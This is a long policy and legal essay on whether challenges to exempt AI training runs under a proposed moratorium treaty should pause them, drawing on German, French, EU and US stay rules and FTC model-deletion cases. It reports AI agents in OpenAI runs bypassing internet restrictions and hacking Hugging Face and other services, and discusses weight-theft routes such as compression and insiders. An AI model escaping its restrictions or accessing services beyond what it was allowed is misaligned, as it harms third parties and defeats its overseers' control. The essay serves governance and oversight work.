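OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman described the pause as a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also complained that the company has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

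Anthropic's case is the closest to a stay, because the company postponed a run that had not begun. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling such a delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was insufficient by January. According to UA.News, he added in a note that smaller research continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

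Sceptics reply that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, pointed out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pre-training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the delay would have done the company almost no harm. The stock-market filing is better evidence than the essay. In it, Anthropic disclosed, among the risks to investors, that it was delaying a new model's pre-training "for more than a month". Even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

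Anthropic's share price is very weak evidence of what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches took that morning's rise as a sign that the market did not regard six weeks as a cost, but noted that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining the MSCI indexes. The essay also called for legislation, which may have moved the price in either direction, and investors had known about the delay since October.

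Voluntary pauses are also an imperfect guide to how much an imposed pause would harm the applicant. A company that chooses when to pause can do so between two stages of work, when a delay does little harm, while a rival that files a challenge will prefer a moment when a delay does more. But a company that wants credit for its caution has a reason to exaggerate what it gave up, and an applicant who opposes a stay has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose. A treaty that provides for inspectors would make such claims easier to check. The reviewing body could ask for the applicant's contracts, a list of the other work it may lawfully do, and records of how it used its chips during earlier pauses.

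### Whether a lost lead counts

If "a few months" in Amodei's argument means three, a 28-day stay uses up nearly a third of a leading company's advantage, and Anthropic's six weeks use up almost half. Tech Trenches quoted Amodei as writing in October that holding back the model Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

A month of delay may also mean losing more progress than it used to. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, halting all of the company's work for 28 days would lose as much progress as it made in 56 days a year earlier. A stay on one run would cause a smaller loss because other work would continue.

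These estimates come from a race without a moratorium. Business Standard noted in its report on the two essays that delay puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue. But a moratorium would stop most rivals. A competitor without an exemption could not train above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could not use the four weeks to overtake the applicant with a bigger model. It could still improve its smaller models, but it could have done that without the stay.

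*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept independent evaluators on its own but thinks any further slowing has to apply to the whole industry. A moratorium does slow the whole industry, so that position weakens an applicant's complaint about losing its lead. The complaint is weaker still if the lead is in general capabilities. The moratorium exists to stop developers from competing over those, and an applicant who received an exemption for a medical model can hardly claim a head start towards superintelligence as a loss.

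The applicant has a better case in three situations. One is when a rival also holds an exemption. If two companies hold exemptions for medical models and a state challenges only one of them, the other may reach hospitals and regulators four weeks earlier. The second company may even be based in the challenging state, which then gains it four weeks for the cost of legal fees, whatever the ruling. The reviewing body should therefore ask whether developers in the challenging state hold exemptions in the same field.

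The applicant also suffers a real loss by waiting if an important competitor is outside the treaty or secretly breaking it. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a treaty without China would leave an American applicant facing much the same competition as today. The MIRI draft would work only if the United States and China both joined, so to claim this loss under it, the applicant would have to show that somebody is actually training outside the rules.

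Finally, the moratorium may be temporary. When it ends, a developer with a completed exempt model would start from a stronger position than one without, so a delay late in the moratorium could deprive the developer of that advantage. If the moratorium has years to run, a 28-day stay is unlikely to matter afterwards, because the developer still has time to finish the model.

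## What a completed run makes impossible to undo

If a tribunal wrongly stays a run, the developer loses money and time, but most of that loss stops growing when the stay is lifted. If a tribunal wrongly lets a run proceed, the harm depends on what exists by the day of the ruling. The developer will have the weights, probably in several copies, and thieves may have another. The engineers will know how to train such a model, and the model may already have produced lasting results, such as a new algorithm or training data for a successor. A judgment can still remedy some of this. The rest is what international courts call irreparable prejudice, harm that a later judgment could not make good, and it grows as the run moves from one stage to the next.

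### Before the weights are finished

On the first evening of a run, there is almost nothing to undo. The weights start as random numbers, and a developer that stops after an hour loses only an hour of chip time.

The checkpoints become valuable as training goes on. If the engineers save one every hour, Run A produces about 140 and Run B about 3,500, though developers usually keep only a selection. A stop order would have to cover every checkpoint the developer kept. If it covered only the latest, the developer could resume from an earlier one and lose a few hours of training.

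Deleting checkpoints early can also be an irreversible mistake. If a tribunal orders the developer to destroy all of Run B's checkpoints on day 21 and later upholds the exemption, the developer must repeat three weeks of computing. Stopping the run and sealing the checkpoints protects the challenger almost as well and lets the developer resume if it wins, so deletion makes sense only after the final ruling.

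### Harm during training

During pre-training, a model only predicts text and cannot act on anything outside the cluster. Later, in reinforcement learning and testing, developers often let it run code and use other software. An AI system that carries out tasks this way, called an agent, can do damage before its training is complete.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes such a case. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, and OpenAI decided not to train that model any further. In two and a half hours, Run B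 would perform 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of the MIRI draft's cap.

OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the agent only asked a chatbot questions. But a developer cannot call back what an agent has sent to an outside service, and the agent could have sent a more harmful message just as easily. No tribunal could have stepped in during those two and a half hours. The training itself was easy to resume. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted work on its most advanced models on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

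The attack on Hugging Face in July did more harm, and it happened during a test of models' hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, a court willing to order a stop would not have known whom to address. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

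All of this evidence comes from one company that works on a far larger scale than Run A, and it concerns agents with access to tools. A modest medical model that only reads scans would pose much less risk while training. But if a run includes reinforcement learning with tools, a reviewing body should not assume that the danger begins only when the model is finished.

### Finished weights and stolen copies

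Once training ends, the weights are a large file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer routinely copies the file because it needs backups, its testers need access, and every group of chips that answers users' questions has to hold the weights in memory. If the developer rents chips, some copies are in other companies' buildings. A court can still deal with all the copies as long as the developer knows where they are and obeys orders.

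A court order would not stop a thief from using stolen model weights or passing them on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stolen weights pose risks similar to those of models whose developers publish the weights, and thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. That is somewhat reassuring, because weights have been worth stealing for several years, but a competent thief would keep quiet and the victim might not notice. The review also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

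*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two advantages for the defender: the weight file is large, and a model's normal output is predictable because it is mostly text. If a data centre let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers holding a one-terabyte model, smuggling out the whole file would take 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) weakens this protection, because an attacker who has broken into the server may be able to shrink the file first. Shrinking it to a tenth of its size would cut the theft to 10 days. If the theft began when Run A ended, a ruling as fast as the one in the *Saiga* case would come too late to stop the theft of the smaller file, but before the full file could be taken.

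Limits on outgoing traffic do not stop an employee from carrying the file out, a route the 2025 paper does not address. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and reports that states recruit insiders or place their own people through deceptive applications for remote jobs. It cites a recommendation by the research institute RAND to reduce the number of people with access. A developer that trains during a challenge could follow that advice with little disruption, because few people need the weights before the ruling.

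A thief still needs chips to run the model, and a moratorium could restrict them. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues, in their version of the draft, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Together, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte model. The rule would therefore keep a thief from serving millions of users, but a small group with a stolen copy could still run it for its own purposes.

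### Deletion as a remedy

If no copy has escaped, a court that finds the exemption unlawful could order the developer to destroy the weights. The clearest precedents come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's announcement, Everalbum turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data of people who had not consented, and any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or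 videos.

The last requirement was new. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote, as quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, that the Commission had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep algorithms built on "ill-gotten data". Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of what it gained, because training spreads the data's influence throughout the weights, as explained in *Position* (2026), a paper about infringement during training. If a run was unlawful because of its size, there may be no improper data to delete, so a remedy would have to apply to the model itself.

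Everalbum is an imperfect model for a challenged exemption. It lost its algorithms because the FTC accused it of deceiving people, whereas the developer in the earlier example would have trained with the agency's permission. A tribunal might well hesitate to destroy lawfully made property. A treaty that allows training during a challenge should therefore state in advance that the developer must give up the weights if the challenge succeeds, so that it knows the risk before starting the run.

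Deletion also takes less from a developer whose run was small. A developer that deleted Run A's weights but kept its code and data could make an equivalent model within a week, whereas repeating Run B would take months on a cluster that inspectors would be unlikely to miss. Because Run A is easy to repeat, a deletion order does the applicant less harm if it turns out to be wrong, but it also gives the challenger less security.

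The timing of the Everalbum case shows another weakness of deletion as a remedy. The company built its face datasets between September 2017 and August 2019, and the FTC's order became final in May 2021, so Everalbum could use what it had made for at least 21 months. Deleting the models did not undo what its business customers had already done with them.

### Whether an outsider can check a deletion

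An inspector who watches a developer erase a file cannot know that no other copy exists without searching every place where one could be. Perez notes that outsiders cannot readily confirm the deletion of a model, so the FTC's orders against Everalbum and, later, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid rely on sworn certification by the companies. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC promised to publish. The FTC's announcement put the maximum penalty at $43,280 for each violation of a final order. That would be a weak threat to the owner of weights that cost $877 million, unless the authority could count many violations.

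A more recent case offers even less evidence of deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without accusing Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai then deleted both the photos and the models trained on them, some twelve years after receiving the photos. But according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified only the deletion of the photos to the FTC, and gave its assurance about the models to the office of a congresswoman, Lori Trahan. No outsider has verified the company's claims, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

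Researchers are working on better ways to verify that a company has deleted a model, but most of these methods solve a related problem. European data protection authorities may order a company to retrain a model that it developed with unlawfully processed data, and cryptographers have designed proofs that let a company show, without revealing the weights, that it has removed particular data from a model's training. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs do not show that the company has put the updated model into service. Proving that it has kept no hidden copy of either the old or the updated model is harder still.

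In another method, the developer hands over a transcript of its training, and inspectors repeat a small section in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same weights. This could show that the weights presented for deletion came from the challenged run and not from a decoy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a data centre is 1 to 6 years away and says it is unclear how well the method would work against a party that cheats. Even a perfect check would not reveal a copy taken out of the building before the inspectors arrived.

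Inspectors may find it more practical to look for use of the model than for copies of it. Some chips can already issue a signed report of the software they run, using the manufacturer's built-in keys. If all large clusters did this, a hidden copy would be of little use for serving customers. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technology currently suits tasks on a single chip better than whole frontier runs. For now, inspectors would learn most by being present from the first day and logging every copy as the developer makes it. An exemption would have to require this before the run begins, because nobody can reliably reconstruct such a log afterwards.

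### What the engineers learn and what the model makes

Even after deleting every copy of the model, the developer would still know how to train it. During a run, engineers learn which data and settings work, how to recover from failures and how quickly the model's abilities grow. A court could order them to destroy code and logs, but they would remember much of what they learned, and some of them would eventually work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing, because better methods can make AI more capable without more computation. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions can slow the spread of a method, but the people who developed it would still know how to use it.

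Secrecy might not protect a method for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, though a worldwide moratorium would probably lengthen that time. Some of the knowledge gained from a run would also be useful. If a medical run unexpectedly produced a model with dangerous abilities, the agency would want to know before it granted the next exemption.

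A model's work can also outlast the model, and that work can begin as soon as the developer starts using the model internally. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major standards meant to protect data against future quantum computers. Business Standard reported that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in aspects of those standards, although the company and independent cryptographers saw no practical threat to current systems. If a court had then ordered Anthropic to delete those models, the algorithm would have remained. Such discoveries can also help defenders. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

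Through distillation, engineers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities. That training might take less than 10²² FLOP, in which case the MIRI draft would not even require a report. An order to delete "the model" would not cover the smaller one. The Everalbum settlement avoided a similar gap by covering every model developed with users' photos. An order about an exempt run could likewise cover every model trained on the exempt model's output, provided the developer had to keep a record of those models.

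Anthropic has announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve future ones. If the developer of Run A did the same, the wait would end on day 20, one day before a ruling that came as quickly as the one in the *Saiga* case. The rule, which Anthropic calls experimental, covers only research on AI capabilities, so it would not have prevented the cryptographic discovery. To keep all these effects reversible, a drafter would have to forbid any use of the finished model until the ruling.

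### After release

Whether a release can be reversed depends on how the developer does it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model, though it loses sales and angers customers, and it cannot take back the answers users have already received. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, as an online service. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez describes how access then returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

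If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, because people around the world will download them within hours and a court will have no list of who did. The same would be true for a challenge if the weights were stolen.

Even where withdrawal is possible, it may not happen in time. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm by AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. The true share is probably lower, since systems stopped early may never appear in a database of harms. But a challenger still has some reason to doubt that later intervention will make up for mistakenly letting a run proceed.

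### Why a completed run may do little lasting harm

The applicant can argue that a model harms nobody if the developer locks the weights away and does not run it before the ruling, because the model then cannot hack anyone, answer dangerous questions or teach a successor. The risk of theft and the engineers' new knowledge would remain. This argument is good if the developer leaves the model unused but poor if the developer merely has not released it, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and the cryptographic discovery came from unreleased models.

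The applicant can also point out that most runs produce models much like existing ones. The medical model in the example would be about the size of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. But size is only a rough guide to capability. Scher and colleagues expect future models trained at the same scale to be more capable, potentially much more, because algorithms and data keep improving. The argument is strongest early in a moratorium and for runs near the cap. Run B would use 100 times the FLOP of gpt-oss-120B, so its developer could not make this argument.

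Delay can also do permanent harm. Suppose the medical model would save 1,000 lives a year once hospitals used it. If a 28-day stay delayed its introduction by 28 days, about 77 people would die who would otherwise have lived, even if the challenge later failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts the benefits for medicine, science and poverty reduction among his reasons for opposing a general pause. MIRI's researchers concede that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, so the two sides disagree mainly about how large the danger is.

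The applicant would need to show that delaying training would delay treatment. A medical model has to go through clinical testing and approval, and the developer may be able to make up a four-week delay during that process. The claim would be much more convincing during an outbreak of a new disease. The number of people harmed by a stay also stops growing soon after the stay ends, whereas a stolen copy of a model stays dangerous for as long as somebody keeps it and it can still do something that other models cannot.

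The table shows what a tribunal could still undo, with costs calculated at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. "Never" means that no order could restore the earlier position, although other measures might limit the damage.

| What the run has led to | Can a ruling still undo it? | At what cost | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under way | Yes, by stopping it | Chip time: $600,000 a day for Run A, $6 million a day for Run B | Until the run ends |
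| Checkpoints and finished weights that only the developer holds | Yes, by deletion, but mostly on the developer's word | Up to $3.5 million for Run A, $877 million for Run B | While the developer can account for every copy |
| Copies on partners' or rented servers | Yes, if the developer has a complete list | A search of every site, on top of the lost weights | Until one copy goes missing |
| Stolen or published weights | Never; limits on chips may hinder their use | Monitoring of chips worldwide | Not at all, once someone else has the file |
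| The engineers' knowledge of the method | Never; secrecy rules may slow its spread | Limits on research and on what staff may share | Perhaps months in an open race, longer under a moratorium |
| Models trained on the model's output | Yes, if the order covers them and the developer kept records | The loss of those models too | Until one of them escapes or the records fail |
| Discoveries made with the model | Only while they remain secret | Loss of any benefit from using them | Until publication or use |
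| Harm done by an agent during training or testing | Partly, through repairs and compensation | Depends on the victim's losses | Data that have left the developer's systems are gone for good |
| A release through the developer's own servers | Yes, by withdrawing access | Lost sales | At any time, but users keep the answers they received |
| Benefits lost while a stay lasts | Money can replace lost chip time but not lives | $16.8 million for Run A and $168 million for Run B over 28 days, if the chips stand idle | The loss grows until the stay ends |

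## Whether a challenge suspends a permit in national and European law

Laws in other fields differ on whether a permit stays in force while a court reviews it. In Germany and Austria, a challenge normally suspends the decision, and anyone who wants to go ahead needs an exception. In France and before the EU courts, the decision stays in force unless the challenger persuades a judge to suspend it. Both approaches have large exceptions, and their results for projects that are hard to undo are more similar than the default rules suggest.

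### Germany and Austria

Under the current section 80 of the German Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection to the authority or an action in court has suspensive effect (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2026). This holds even if the decision benefits one person and burdens another, as a permit for a noisy workshop does. The challenger need not ask for this effect, and *Widerspruchsverfahren* (Wedekind, 2023) treats it as a result of lodging the objection. The Federal Constitutional Court connects the rule with the constitutional right to go to court, because a judgment does little good if the authority has already done something the judgment cannot undo.

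Under the exceptions in Section 80, taxes and public charges remain payable and urgent police orders remain binding during a challenge. A treaty could copy the police exception to keep emergency pauses in force. A statute may remove the suspension in other fields, and the code's main example is third parties' challenges to decisions about investment or jobs. The authority may also order immediate enforcement of a particular decision if it gives written reasons, so the authority that granted a permit can lift the suspension caused by a challenge to it.

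The challenger can then ask a court to restore the suspension, even before bringing the main action. The court may limit its order in time or attach conditions, and in urgent cases the presiding judge can decide alone. If the permit holder has already acted on the permit, the court can order those actions reversed. If the first court dismisses the main action, the suspension ends three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal, even if an appeal is still pending, unless the appeal court extends the suspension.

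Building permits are the best-known exception. Under section 212a of the Federal Building Code, a neighbour's challenge does not suspend the permit, so the owner may build. The challenge still prevents the permit from becoming final, provided that the authority notified the neighbour of the permit (Universität Bonn lecture notes, *Nachbarschutz im Baugenehmigungsverfahren*), so the owner builds at the risk of losing it. A court can also order that a challenge suspend the permit, as the Verwaltungsgericht Koblenz (2023) did for a neighbour's objection on 18 July 2023, 176 days after the authority granted the permit on 23 January. The neighbour may have applied late, but Run B, if started on the day the permit was granted, would have finished a month before the order.

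Under the code, a court weighing the consequences of letting a large infrastructure project such as a railway or power line go ahead should normally suspend only the parts that threaten irreversible harm. The court may also disregard a defect that the authority will obviously correct soon. A tribunal that applied the rule on partial suspension to a training run might let pre-training continue and stop only the later stage in which the model uses tools.

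Austria has a similar default with a narrower exception. Under its Administrative Court Procedure Act, a timely and admissible complaint suspends the decision. The authority may rule out suspension if, after weighing the interests involved, it finds that delay would be dangerous and enforcement cannot wait. A further appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court has no suspensive effect unless the court grants it on request. By that stage a court has already examined the case, so there is less reason to think the decision might be wrong.

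Neither country's default helps an applicant who has been refused a permit. In Germany, the applicant must ask for a separate interim order. Courts are reluctant to grant one that would give the applicant everything sought in the main case.

### Tesla's factory at Grünheide

Tesla was allowed to build much of its car factory in Grünheide, outside Berlin, before the project had final approval. According to MLUK's *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022), a press release from the state's environment ministry, the permit procedure opened on 3 January 2020 and ended with a permit on 4 March 2022. In that time Tesla put up most of the planned buildings, installed much of the machinery and made up to 2,000 car bodies as a test, all at its own risk under 19 early-start permits.

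Section 8a of the Federal Immission Control Act, which covers plants that cause pollution or noise, is the legal basis for starting work before the full permit is granted. LAI's *Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn* (2026), guidance from the federal and state authorities, explains the conditions. The authority must forecast that the full permit is more likely than not, and the forecast must be more solid the more work the company wants to do in advance. Either the company or the public must have a legitimate interest in an early start. The company must promise to pay for all damage, whether or not it was at fault, and to restore the site if the authority refuses the permit. The works must therefore be reversible. The company may test the plant but not run it commercially. Since 2024, companies building on existing industrial sites can ask the authority to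 skip the forecast.

A company that makes an early start does so before it has a permit, while the developer in the Monday example already has its exemption. But both act on a permission that may not last, and there were several disputes at Grünheide over whether work should stop in the meantime.

In the first dispute, the state environment agency allowed Tesla to clear forest on 13 February 2020 and ordered immediate enforcement. Two conservation groups went to court the next day, and the court refused that same day to stop the work, according to Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder)'s *Eilanträge gegen Baumfällarbeiten für das Tesla-Werk Grünheide abgelehnt* (2020). The groups appealed. DW's *Berlin court stops Tesla forest clearance* (2020) reports that late on Saturday 15 February the higher court ordered a temporary halt so that it could consider the appeal. It acted quickly because three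 more days of felling would have finished the clearing, according to JURIST's *Germany court halts development of Tesla ‘Gigafactory’ in forest outside Berlin* (2020). On 20 February the higher court rejected the appeal and the felling resumed.

The halt was a stay that lasted only until the court could decide whether to grant a proper one. In December 2020 the lower court issued another such stay for 82.8 hectares of forest where the groups feared for sand lizards and smooth snakes. According to Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder)'s *Eilantrag des Naturschutzbundes Deutschland, Landesverband Brandenburg e.V. und der Grünen Liga Brandenburg* (2020), the felling was progressing so fast that the application would otherwise have become pointless. Two days after announcing the stay, the court decided against the groups. They did better on appeal, and Euronews' *German court upholds tree felling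 ban at Tesla plant site* (2020) reports that Tesla had to stop clearing some parts of the site.

The German courts managed to act even though the felling would have ended in three days, half the time Run A takes. They are permanent courts with judges available at the weekend, the agency's file was held in the same state, and anyone could see the trees being felled. A treaty tribunal could also issue such short holding orders, but only if its rules allowed a single judge to act on the day of the complaint and the challenger knew about the run.

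The judges also had to decide whether felling a forest counts as reversible. According to LAI, the higher court's February ruling distinguished a commercial forest, which its owner harvests and replants anyway, from a natural forest that has grown over a long time. In December the Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2020) relied on the same distinction, and noted that the local plan already zoned the land for industry. By that test, a run that produces another model like DeepSeek-R1 resembles the commercial forest, and Run B does not. The guidance also reasons that a company can undo nearly all building work, except on listed buildings, so the practical limit is whether it can afford to. This second test would not work for stolen weights.

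The third dispute, over test runs of the machinery, most resembles a dispute over training. The agency allowed the tests on 1 June 2021, and the groups objected on 11 June and went to court on 16 June. On 29 June the Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2021) refused to stop the tests. The court could not tell who would win, because the objection raised many complex questions, some of them about the rules on major accidents. It therefore weighed the two sides' interests. The tests were short and supervised, and the judges expected no serious and irreversible harm. They also faulted the groups for not contesting the permits to build the machinery and for waiting until much of it was in place.

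Teßmer, a lawyer, notes in his slides *Spannungsverhältnis zwischen vorzeitigem Maßnahmebeginn und effektivem Rechtsschutz* (2023) that authorities usually plan and approve large projects in stages. Challengers at Grünheide therefore had to contest each stage in time. If a treaty treats pre-training and post-training as separate runs, a state that lets the first pass may likewise be accused of objecting too late when it challenges the second. The drafter could prevent this by stating that silence about one stage does not weaken an objection to the next.

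When the agency granted the final permit, it ordered immediate enforcement at Tesla's request, so objections did not suspend the permit. The right to build took effect at once, but MLUK reports that Tesla could not begin operating until the authorities had checked several conditions, including the equipment for measuring air pollution and the fire precautions.

If the agency had refused the permit, Tesla would have had to tear the plant down. The state took that possibility seriously. Bloomberg News' *Tesla forced to halt some Berlin site work over missed payment* (2020) reported that the state halted some of the work when a deposit for the demolition, which a Berlin newspaper put at €100 million, did not arrive on time. But it is much harder to refuse a permit for a factory that already stands than for one that is only planned. The permit's more than 400 conditions are some evidence that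 the agency really examined the project, but nobody can know how it would have decided if nothing had been built. A tribunal that could order the deletion of a model worth $877 million would face the same pressure to let it stand.

### France and the EU courts

In French law, by contrast, going to court does not suspend a decision unless a statute or the court provides otherwise (Article L. 4 of the Code of Administrative Justice). French lawyers justify this rule by the presumption that official decisions are lawful and by the need to keep public services running while courts deliberate. The challenger can ask for a suspension under Article L. 521-1, but must show that the matter is urgent and that at least one argument raises serious doubt about whether the decision is lawful. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, finds urgency where the decision does sufficiently serious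 and immediate harm to a public interest or to the challenger's interests.

The French planning code presumes that a request to suspend a building permit is urgent, so the challenger only has to show serious doubt about the permit's legality. The presumption builds on the Conseil d'État's reasoning that a building is hard to reverse, so urgency normally exists when work is about to begin or has begun. Once the building is nearly complete, there is little work left to suspend. If an authority approved a project without any environmental impact study where the law required one, the judge must suspend the approval whether or not the case is urgent.

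Germany and France have opposite default rules on whether a challenge suspends a permit, but they treat building permits in nearly the same way. The owner may start building, and a neighbour who objects has to go to court quickly.

Similarly, under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an action before the EU courts does not suspend an EU decision, but the court may order suspension if it considers that the circumstances require it. The party asking for suspension must show that its case is not obviously unfounded and that, without suspension, it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court then weighs the interests on both sides. It does not usually count financial loss as irreparable, because money can make up for it later, but it makes an exception where a company might not survive.

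A case brought by Sweden is close to the rival state's challenge in the Monday example. In September 2016 the European Commission authorised a company to keep supplying paint pigments containing lead chromate for certain uses. Sweden challenged the authorisation because it thought safer alternatives existed, and the EU's General Court annulled it in March 2019. The challenge did not suspend the authorisation, so for two and a half years, long enough to complete Run A 150 times, the company held a valid permission that it should never have received.

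The court can move much faster when it sees irreversible harm. In July 2017 the Commission asked it to stop Poland from logging in the Białowieża Forest, one of Europe's last old-growth forests. The court's vice-president ordered a halt a week later, before Poland could respond. In November the court confirmed the order and threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day, and in April 2018 it ruled against Poland. Białowieża is the kind of natural forest that the German judges contrasted with Tesla's commercial one. Here too, the judges stopped the work because they thought the forest would not grow back within any useful time.

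### Chemicals and aircraft

EU law sets opposite defaults for appeals against the decisions of two agencies that deal with safety. Under Article 91 of the REACH regulation on chemicals, a company's appeal to the European Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal suspends the agency's decision, such as one on what safety data a manufacturer must supply. An appeal to the equivalent board of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not suspend the decision, but the agency may suspend it if it considers that the circumstances allow.

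The difference makes sense given what the appeals delay. A chemicals appeal typically postpones an expensive study, often one on animals. If the study went ahead and the company then won, neither the spending nor the animals' deaths could be reversed. But the substance stays on the market during the appeal, so suspension can harm the public if the study would have revealed a danger. In aviation, the contested decision may withdraw a certificate because the agency considers an aircraft unsafe. If an appeal suspended the withdrawal, the aircraft could keep flying until the ruling.

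Neither rule directly fits a dispute over a training exemption, because both usually involve a company contesting an order addressed to itself. But the aviation rule would suit a developer's appeal against an emergency pause.

### Protests against US government contracts

In the United States, a prompt protest against the award of a federal contract automatically suspends work on it, and the protest must be decided within 100 days. A company that loses a competition for a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, the agency that awarded the contract must order the winner to stop work if the GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of a required debriefing. The suspension lasts until the GAO decides. A company that misses these deadlines may still get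 a ruling, but work does not stop automatically.

The agency can override the stop if it finds in writing that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States or that urgent and compelling circumstances do not permit waiting. The protester can contest the override in the Court of Federal Claims. The act also guards against agencies overriding the stop to make the result irreversible. If the agency relied on the best interests of the United States, the GAO must recommend a remedy without considering what it would cost to end the contract and hold a new competition. A treaty could adopt the same principle, so that a developer that trained despite a challenge could not argue that its model had become too valuable to delete.

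NASA's lunar lander contract is an example of this rule. On 16 April 2021, NASA chose SpaceX alone to build a lander for astronauts, for $2.89 billion. Two other bidders, Blue Origin and Dynetics, protested ten days later, on 26 April, and NASA told SpaceX to stop work under the contract. On 30 July, 95 days after the protests, the GAO rejected both, holding that NASA had reserved the right to choose only one company.

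Blue Origin then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, where a suit does not automatically stop the contract. NASA agreed to pause until 1 November in return for a fast timetable, and the court ruled against Blue Origin on 4 November. The pauses lasted more than five months in total. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, said afterwards that the agency had lost nearly seven months to litigation, and he moved the planned landing to 2025 at the earliest, though he also gave other reasons for the delay. The pauses kept NASA's money and engineers out of the project, but SpaceX went on developing its Starship rocket with its own money and landed a prototype successfully in May, during the first pause.

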